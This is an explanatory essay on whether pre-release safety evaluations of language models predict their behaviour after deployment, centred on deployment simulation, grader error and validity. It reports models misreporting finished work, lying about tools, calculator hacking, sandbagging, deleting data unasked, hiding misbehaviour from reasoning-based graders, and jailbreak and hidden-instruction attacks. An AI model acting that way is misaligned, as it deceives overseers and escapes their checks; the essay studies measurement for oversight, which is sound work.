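# How well safety evaluations of AI models predict their behaviour after deployment

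## What safety tests measure before release, and what it means for them to predict

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can or does behave harmfully. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run many of these tests before each release and publish the scores in a document called a system card. They use the scores to help decide whether to release the model, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes an evaluation as an inference from what a model did in the test to what it will do in deployment, when real people use it under conditions the test did not include. Researchers disagree about how far that inference holds, partly over the evidence and partly because they use "predict" to mean several different things.

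### From prompt to score

Most evaluations follow the same steps. The tester assembles a set of prompts, sends each one to the model and records the response. A grader, sometimes a person but often another language model, labels each response as showing the unwanted behaviour or not. The score is the share of responses with a given label. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets that different teams can run on different models. They found that 79 per cent reduced safety to this kind of pass or fail rate, and that 68 per cent used single exchanges of one prompt and one response.

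OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a typical safety test. The company collected conversations from real use that its existing models had not handled well, and had the new models respond to them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family, stayed within company policy in 94.8 per cent of responses to prompts about sexual content and 70.8 per cent of responses to prompts about gore.

Every step of a safety test involves choices and can introduce errors. AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues examine closely, uses a language model to grade responses. The model's grades agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), so the two still differed on some responses. How scores are calculated can also change how models rank. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a test of the quality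 and safety of health advice, where the older GPT-5.5 has a raw score of 58.4 and GPT-6 Astra 56.9. Longer answers have more chances to collect points, so OpenAI applies a sensible correction for length, which puts Astra ahead by 58.3 to 56.5.

### Ability, propensity and safeguards

Some tests measure capabilities, such as whether a model can find a security flaw or plan an attack. Others measure propensities, or how readily a model does something in a given range of situations. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capabilities as what the subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do.

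Capability and propensity require different evidence. Kaur points out that one reproduced success shows that a model can produce a harmful output, while a run of failures shows very little about inability, because another way of asking might have worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a further difficulty, citing experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging. A single case shows little about propensity, which depends on how often a model behaves in a given way.

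A test that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra shows how testers try to isolate propensity. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second, illegitimate target in the software around the test. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra solved a few of the hard problems legitimately, so its restraint is unlikely to be due to a lack of skill. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured what models would do if they had dangerous tools and found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity, so a tester cannot infer one from the other.

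The statistical models for ability and propensity also differ. In the usual model of ability, the chance of success on a task rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty, so more ability never hurts. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends this to propensities such as risk aversion, where too little or too much can cause failure. Each task has a lower and an upper limit, and an AI model is most likely to succeed when its propensity lies between them.

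Testers evaluate safeguards separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions from a model. They include training the model to refuse and software outside the model, such as classifiers that scan a conversation and block it. Testers attack safeguards by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, or by hiding hostile instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. The security firm Gray Swan used hidden instructions to attack a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. It estimated a success rate of 8.5 per cent when an attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

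Harm after release generally requires a model that can cause it, a situation in which the model does so, and safeguards that miss it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported on two of these conditions for Claude Opus 5. In a test of running an online influence campaign, a "helpful-only" version of the model fell well short of the skill an autonomous operation would need, and the fully trained model refused the task. These are independent reasons for reassurance, but the first would no longer hold for a more skilled successor, and a good jailbreak might get around the refusal.

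### What makes a score valid

Much of the vocabulary comes from psychologists, who met a similar problem with tests of intelligence and personality. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes several ways to show that a test is valid. To study predictive validity, an investigator gives the test, waits, measures the outcome separately and computes how well the two agree. For an AI model, the score would come from before release and the outcome from the conversations that followed. Concurrent validity is the same comparison with both measurements made at about the same time. A developer could run an inexpensive test on a model already in use and compare the score with that week's misbehaviour rate, the share of responses that show the unwanted behaviour. The test does not have to resemble the outcome in either case. In Cronbach and Meehl's example,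 an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. It matters when no single outcome would settle the question, as with anxiety in people or honesty in models. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That number needs no interpretation if the aim is only to predict sweating. To claim that the test measures "anxiety proneness", one would also have to show that its scores correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, performance under electric shock and other anxiety scales, and that they don't correlate with factors that could offer a rival explanation, such as social class or career ambitions.

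AI evaluators often make the same inference from a behaviour to a trait. OpenAI counts how often its models misreport their own work in coding tasks, for example by claiming to have run a check they never ran. It also calls such deception a plausible proxy for a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety. The count alone cannot establish that tendency. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) requires results behind such broad claims to generalise across situations and scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into a working agent by giving it tools and calling it repeatedly.

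Researchers disagree about how to establish construct validity for a language model. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, the property must exist inside the subject and cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too much to ask for language models, since nobody can yet say what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane requires only evidence for the conclusions that people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that it leaves the property vague, and he prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach, in which a property gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other properties and to behaviour. He is writing about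 capabilities such as reasoning, however. The inferential account seems more relevant to a release decision, because the developer has to justify a particular conclusion about future use, whatever trait underlies the score.

A factor shared by many scores can also largely reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard methods for extracting a general capability from public leaderboard results mostly recovered the models' size.

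A score can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," Cronbach and Meehl wrote. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol broke policy on sexual content in 5.2 per cent of its responses to the hard prompts, while OpenAI's forecast for ordinary use was about 0.07 per cent. OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard prompts do not represent average production traffic (the conversations a deployed model handles). The hard prompts could be excellent for finding weaknesses or comparing two models and still be worthless for estimating how often users will meet the problem.

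Even the type of flaw in a test can depend on the claim its score is used to support. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a cap on how much text an agent may process during a test. The cap distorts the measurement if the score is meant to show what the model can do. But if the score is meant to describe the model with a particular scaffold and budget, the cap is part of what is being tested, and the uncertainty is about whether the result applies to other budgets.

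### Order, direction and size

A test score may have some predictive value but less than its reader assumes. The least demanding use of a score is to judge which of two models is worse. A customer choosing between them only needs the model with more failures in the test to also have more failures in use.

Predicting direction means saying whether a behaviour will become more or less common once a new model replaces an old one. It differs from ranking because it compares behaviour over time, and the users, instructions and safeguards may all change along with the model. Even if the new model is safer than the old one on identical prompts, the behaviour could become more common because people start to trust the new model with riskier work.

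Calibration, the most demanding of these, is how closely the predicted rates match the observed ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) judge their forecasts separately on direction and calibration. They also assess coverage, which is whether any important kind of misbehaviour they had not been tracking appeared after release.

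In an invented example of why the separation matters, a developer predicts how often three successive models will show some behaviour, then measures the rates after release.

| Model | Predicted cases per 100,000 responses | Observed cases per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 200 |
| C | 40 | 400 |

The developer predicted the ranking and direction correctly, and the behaviour doubles with each release as predicted. The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, the highest possible value, but every prediction is ten times too low. Correlation cannot be used to detect this error because its formula subtracts each column's average and divides by its spread, which cancels the factor of ten.

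If the developer had set a release limit of 50 cases per 100,000, all three models would have passed on their predicted rates, and all three would have exceeded the limit in use. At ten million responses a day, model C would produce 40,000 cases a day instead of the expected 4,000. Williams and colleagues use a measure that does detect such errors, dividing the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller, which gives 10 for each row of the table.

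A developer can correct a constant tenfold underestimate by multiplying the next prediction by ten, but finding the error takes outcome data from earlier releases. Williams and colleagues tried a similar correction on OpenAI's hard-prompt scores. For each behaviour, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of the test failure rate to the logarithm of the failure rate in production, then used the line to predict the production rate for a new model. They had only three earlier models to fit each line to. For extremist content, all three had recorded no failures in the test, so the scores held almost no information about how the production rate would vary.

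Good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking either. If a test predicts a rate of 20 for each of three models and the observed rates are 18, 20 and 22, each prediction is off by about a tenth at most, but the predictions give no way to rank the models.

### Why the outcome is hard to observe

Checking a test's predictions requires measuring what the model did after release, and developers hold the logs. Even their measurements are partial. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Their analysis, which nobody outside the company can repeat, left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and all traffic from outside software that calls the model directly.

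Graders also make mistakes, which distort the measured rate more when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, and a grader catches every case but also wrongly flags one innocent response in a thousand. It will flag about 110 responses, of which 100 are false alarms, so the measured rate will be eleven times the true one. If the developer used the same grader for the forecast, the forecast may also come out near 110, and would then match the measured outcome even though both were wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 card that its automatic labels may lack precision for uncommon behaviours. Cronbach and Meehl described the same general problem in psychiatric ratings, where the outcome measure may be no more valid than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a crooked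 desk blotter.

Incident reports from users or the press don't show how many conversations took place in total, so they can't establish how often incidents occur. Fifty reported cases might have come from a million conversations or from a billion, and the rate would be a thousand times higher in the first case. The number of reports also depends on whether people noticed the harm and reported it.

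Safeguards also make it harder to compare test results with behaviour after release. OpenAI runs most of its tests on the model without safeguards, whereas a deployed model works behind classifiers that can stop an answer before the user reads it. A low rate of harm in use might therefore be due to the model's own behaviour or to the classifiers. Safeguards change between releases, too. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, so a fall in hacking incidents after that release would be weak evidence about the model itself. Changes in forecasting method can cause a similar problem. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it later changed its method so much that it judged a fair check against the production rates infeasible.

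Because outcomes after deployment are so hard to observe, researchers hold three views about what can be concluded from a safety score. Some think tests built from real use can predict misbehaviour, especially deployment simulation, which replays past conversations but has the new model write the response. Others think passing tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in untested situations, especially where harm would be rare and severe. A third group thinks a score describes a model in a particular setting, including its instructions, tools and users. Some in this group compare safety scores to penetrance in medicine, the share of people with a gene variant who develop the associated condition, which can vary with the group studied.

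## The case that tests built from real use can forecast misbehaviour

Opinion polls work because a random sample resembles the population it comes from, and the same reasoning can apply to AI models. To estimate how often a new model will misbehave, a developer can take a random sample of people's conversations with the old model, have the new one reply, and count the replies that contain misbehaviour. If 200,000 replies contain 100 cases of harassment, the estimate is 50 per 100,000, and chance alone would typically shift it by only about a tenth. The developer doesn't have to guess beforehand which prompts will cause trouble, and the conversations contain few signs that they are part of a test. Once the model is in use, the developer can count again in real conversations and check how accurate the estimate was.

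### From scoring predictions to replaying conversations

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published an early version of the idea in 2024. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposed testing how well developers understand their models by showing them the results of one set of evaluations and asking them to predict the results of another set without running it. In Chan's example, a regulator asks for yes-or-no predictions about whether the model will succeed at each new task. A developer that does little better than chance probably can't predict how the model will behave in the wider world either, so the regulator might demand more tests or block the release. Chan also pointed out that underestimating a model's dangers may be worse than overestimating them, because releasing the model could then cause more harm.

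Chan was unsure the exercise would be worth the trouble, since a worried developer could just run more evaluations. Another weakness is that both sets consist of tests, so a developer might predict one test from another very well and still be wrong about what users will encounter.

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published work on "production evaluations", which they built from past ChatGPT conversations to predict how models would behave in real use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that work could predict whether a behaviour was about to become far more common. The card also estimated that 99.9534 per cent of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs before any safeguards outside the model. By June 2026, Williams and colleagues had compared forecasts of this kind, which they called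 deployment simulation, with what happened after release.

### How the method works

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
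3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, settles on a grader prompt for each one and counts how often each occurs. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the two sets of rates.

Williams and colleagues write D_Y for the mix of prefixes from model Y's traffic, and X → Y for a simulation in which model X replies to prefixes from that mix. For example, in 5.4 → 5.2, GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. For a category of misbehaviour c, r_c(X → Y) is the rate in the simulation and r_c(X) is the rate once X is in use. The forecast is that the two rates will be equal.

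In the simulation, the new model writes only one reply per conversation, and any earlier replies in the prefix come from the old model. The simulation therefore misses how people react to the new model's replies. A more permissive model, for example, might encourage someone to ask for more. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

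### The test on the GPT-5 series

The study covers only the "Thinking" versions of four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. These versions reason in writing before they answer. Of the 1.3 million conversations, about 200,000 came from each of the periods when GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were in use, and about 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4. The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026.

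Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, sexual content and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies. The researchers excluded OpenAI's own staff and all traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, as well as business accounts and the other traffic mentioned earlier. The main results therefore apply to consumer chat rather than to agents.

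They compared the forecasts with two others. For the first, they fitted a line to earlier releases' results on OpenAI's hard prompts, which they could do for nine of the disallowed-content categories. For the second, they assumed that each behaviour would stay exactly as common as it had been with the previous model. This "no change" forecast requires no extra work, and it is hard to improve on when successive models behave alike.

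The researchers preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that they put them on public record before looking at the results:

- **H1:** the simulation forecasts GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than "no change".
- **H2:** it forecasts them more accurately than the hard prompts.
- **H3:** no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in at least about 0.003 per cent of ChatGPT replies.

The threshold in H3 comes from the sample size. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 replies. A behaviour at the threshold would appear about 20 times on average, so it would be unlikely to appear fewer than ten times by chance.

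For H1 and H2, they scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If the forecast rate is p and the graders flag K replies out of N, the penalty is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N. The same proportional error adds more to the penalty when the behaviour is common, so being wrong by a factor of two matters far more at 300 cases per 100,000 than at 3.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were still blind. However, OpenAI did not have the revised forecasts when it decided to release the model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the research, calls the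 GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered and does not mention the revision.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also found two mistakes in their analysis. They had miscalculated the hard-prompt predictions and had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting these mistakes made the simulation look worse, and they published all three versions. The p-values below give the probability of an advantage at least as large as the observed one if the simulation were no better than its rival.

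| Version of the analysis | Simulation against "no change" (H1) | Simulation against hard prompts (H2) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, blind to outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| April forecasts with mistakes corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release were not clearly more accurate than those from either alternative method. The corrected forecasts were more accurate than those from the hard prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation of H2, because they made the last corrections after seeing the results. I put more weight on the size of some of the differences. GPT-5.4 passed all the hard prompts on non-violent crime, which led to a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000. The simulation gave a forecast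 of 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4.

### Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common

The simulation was best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. When the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times out of 13 (92 per cent), and the hard prompts did so 7 times (54 per cent). Across all 20 categories, including the deceptive behaviours that the hard prompts don't cover, the simulation was right for 84 per cent of changes that large. Including smaller changes narrows the gap on disallowed content, to 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the hard prompts.

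Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation's lead would be much smaller, at 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. But the hard prompts did miss real rises in extremist content with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The simulation's one miss was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

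Direction is easier to predict than size partly because the researchers could compare one simulation with another. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both simulated rates were much too low, but comparing them gave the correct prediction that little would change. OpenAI has since adopted this kind of comparison for its release documents. In the GPT-5.6 card, it compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both tend to cancel. It tests each difference at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would show a significant difference by chance.

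### Why a correlation of 0.91 did not beat "no change"

The predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across the 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's announcement gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates would not change (p = 0.66).

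The two results are compatible because some behaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 322 replies per 100,000 and gave disallowed help with self-harm in about 4. Any method that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will show a high correlation, and the previous model's rates already do this. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the observed rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change", with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

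A few categories show where the simulation gained and lost. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
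| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The strongest evidence for the method is its forecast of lying about tools. The behaviour became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5 per cent of the new rate. A forecast of "no change" cannot predict such a rise. But compared with that forecast, the simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools. The scoring rule gives more weight to common behaviours, so the simulation's 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts counted against it more than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

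Williams and colleagues reply that the forecasts did well where it mattered, in the categories that changed most. The simulation came closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. This is weaker support than it looks, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for categories that changed this much, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

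The April forecasts implied that rates in eight categories would change at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's real rates. Five of the eight moved in the predicted direction. In the other three, harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the forecast was a fall but the real rate rose. Overall, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low and seven were too high, and Chan considered forecasts that were too low the worse error. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that if the method sometimes makes large errors, a developer who sees a large predicted change can't be sure whether it is real.

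### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking provides both some of the best evidence for the method and its worst failure. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its trainers intended.

Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had with GPT-5, before the problem existed, and replayed them using GPT-5.1. Their automated audit detected the behaviour. Someone designing a test by hand would have had to think of this odd behaviour first. The researchers call the result encouraging but limited, since it involves a single behaviour that was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which fits H3 if the audit is as sensitive as they assumed.

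The forecast rate of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2. The forecast implied that calculator hacking would almost disappear, when it was about to triple. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. OpenAI had improved the simulation by then, but because the GPT-5.4 forecast was far too low, the zero result still needs to be checked against real traffic.

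### An unfaithful copy or a different mix of conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product, or because people's conversations change once the new model arrives. After release, a developer can separate these causes by running one more simulation, in which the new model replies to prefixes from its own traffic. For GPT-5.4, leaving out the category label:

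r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The left-hand side is the whole forecast error. The first factor on the right compares simulated with real replies for the same model and the same traffic, so it measures the effect of the test environment. The second factor compares conversations from different sources, with the model and environment held fixed. The two factors can cancel, so the forecast would look perfect if the environment halved a rate and the older conversations doubled it.

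Williams and colleagues found that the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a fault they have since fixed, in which their software generated replies differently from the live product. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't know in advance what people will ask. Using only the most recent conversations might help with changes in what people ask, since rates of misbehaviour drift from week to week even for a single model.

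However, the evidence comes from only one release, and GPT-5.4 was a similar product to GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a new model could do something quite different, such as use a new kind of tool. People would then start conversations that the old traffic doesn't contain.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the system "still experimental" and acknowledged that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July, replaying GPT-5.5's own traffic gave a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors on misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. These figures measure only how faithfully the replay reproduced the deployment environment. A real forecast could also be wrong because users' requests change.

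### Simulating tools for agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests to other computers. The result of each call depends on the state of systems that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets.

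Williams and colleagues instead had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes a plausible result. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI staff and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any network failure that happened at the time
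- a copy of the code as it stood then, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, a judge model was shown the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and asked to pick the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulation half the time. It chose the simulation 11.6 per cent of the time at first, and 49.5 per cent once the simulator had all four aids. The GPT-5.5 card reports 47.5 per cent for an earlier version with fewer aids. The rate was about 42 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI used a newer judge for those two, so the simulator may not have become any less realistic.

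Fooling a judge is only indirect evidence that the misbehaviour rates will be right. A better check is to have GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks with simulated tools, and when it did, the rates roughly matched those in the real traffic. One forecast can also be compared with what happened later. OpenAI's simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring showed increases of similar size when staff used the model. That is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures for the match, and some of the prefixes came from staff already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which a true pre-deployment forecast could not draw on.

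In September 2026, OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Graders flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53 per cent, although they flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. The card does not compare this forecast with Astra's later behaviour. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original traffic, so the replays may have looked less natural to the model than ordinary work.

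### Using public conversations instead

Only developers have recent production traffic, so it is hard for anyone else to run these simulations. A possible substitute is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in production.

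The WildChat simulation had an average error of 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own recent data. It correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given behaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is a modest result for choosing between models, but surprisingly good given that the conversations are two or three years out of date and many are very short. About two-thirds have no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting.

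Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two of the same researchers, report somewhat different figures in a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Graders outside OpenAI usually can't read a model's private reasoning, so both analyses measured how much accuracy drops without it. The average error on misaligned behaviour rises from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the paper, and from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold in the post. Sheahan and Carroll say some numbers differ because the post covers two additional models, o3 and GPT-5. The post also tracks a slightly different list of 19 behaviours, with biological risk added and two others removed. The paper's figures match the main study better because they use the same models and categories.

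In both analyses, results on WildChat helped predict behaviour in production. Sheahan and Carroll found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat and production rates, and 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. WildChat even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use. When they ranked the models separately on each behaviour, the average rank correlation with production was 0.57.

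Predictions based on WildChat were much less accurate for six behaviours that the researchers associate with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these behaviours about 37 times as large as those for other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all misaligned behaviour, since six of the eight categories in that average are the agent-like ones. They may have calculated the two figures differently, perhaps without the adjustment that limits extreme ratios when a behaviour is very rare. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but some gap is expected because WildChat contains few conversations in which a model works through a long task with tools.

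### The same grader on both sides

The most serious objection to all these results is that the same graders score the forecast and the outcome, so the two can agree even when both are wrong. Graders can miss cases as well as raise false alarms, so users could see far more harassment than either rate implies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their grading procedures may be imperfect, and define their rates as the outputs of those fixed procedures.

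The study tests whether simulated replies resemble real ones, so it makes sense to use the same grader for both. Changing the grader would make a difference in grading look like a difference in behaviour. People can check the grader separately by labelling a sample of conversations themselves, and OpenAI did some of this for its coding monitor. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as serious misbehaviour, the monitor recognised 97.6 per cent over repeated runs. On 63 borderline cases it recognised 69 per cent. When the researchers removed the relevant category from its instructions, to imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, it rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious.

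Comparing two models with the same grader doesn't fully solve the problem either. The error-prone grader in the earlier example raises about 100 false alarms per 100,000 replies, so if the true rate doubled from 10 to 20, the measured rate would rise only from about 110 to 120. A simulation that missed the doubling would still look well calibrated, and so would a forecast of no change. Stable false alarms could also raise the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

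Grader errors can also differ between models. GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's hard prompts about hate, but staff found that the grader had penalised translations that the company's policy allows. OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms about fabricated facts, possibly more for one model than another. Fabricated facts was one of the categories where the simulation did worst relative to a forecast of "no change", so grading errors may explain part of that gap.

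Forecast rates depend heavily on how they are measured. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 56 in 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would violate its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of that sixfold drop must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI samples, simulates or grades conversations.

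Graders for deception rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, so they may miss misbehaviour that the reasoning doesn't reveal, however many conversations are replayed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. If a new model misbehaves as often as its predecessor but reveals less of it in its reasoning, the measured rate will fall in both simulation and production, and the forecast will seem correct. Researchers would need independent evidence, such as human review of the model's actions or confirmed reports from users, to distinguish this from a real improvement.

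## The case that passing tests says little about untested situations

Replaying past conversations tests a new model only in situations where people have already used an older one. Tests that researchers write by hand cover only situations that somebody has imagined. Sceptics think these limits matter most for severe harm, which may need an unusual combination of circumstances, such as an impossible task, a fault in the surrounding software and a model skilled enough to exploit it. Random sampling can't help if a situation is absent from past traffic and nobody has thought of it.

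### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between models' performance in tests before release and in the real world. It gives three reasons for this gap. Many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, good benchmark results don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might fail. As an example of the last problem, it cites Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who found that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get round a model's safety training.

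Bengio and colleagues overstate how strongly two studies support the claim about behaviour in use. In the first, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models to sound warmer. Their instructions for making answers warmer required all factual details and technical accuracy to stay unchanged. The warm models still became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment, but Ibrahim and colleagues found these errors in experiments, so a better-chosen test can detect a change that standard benchmarks miss.

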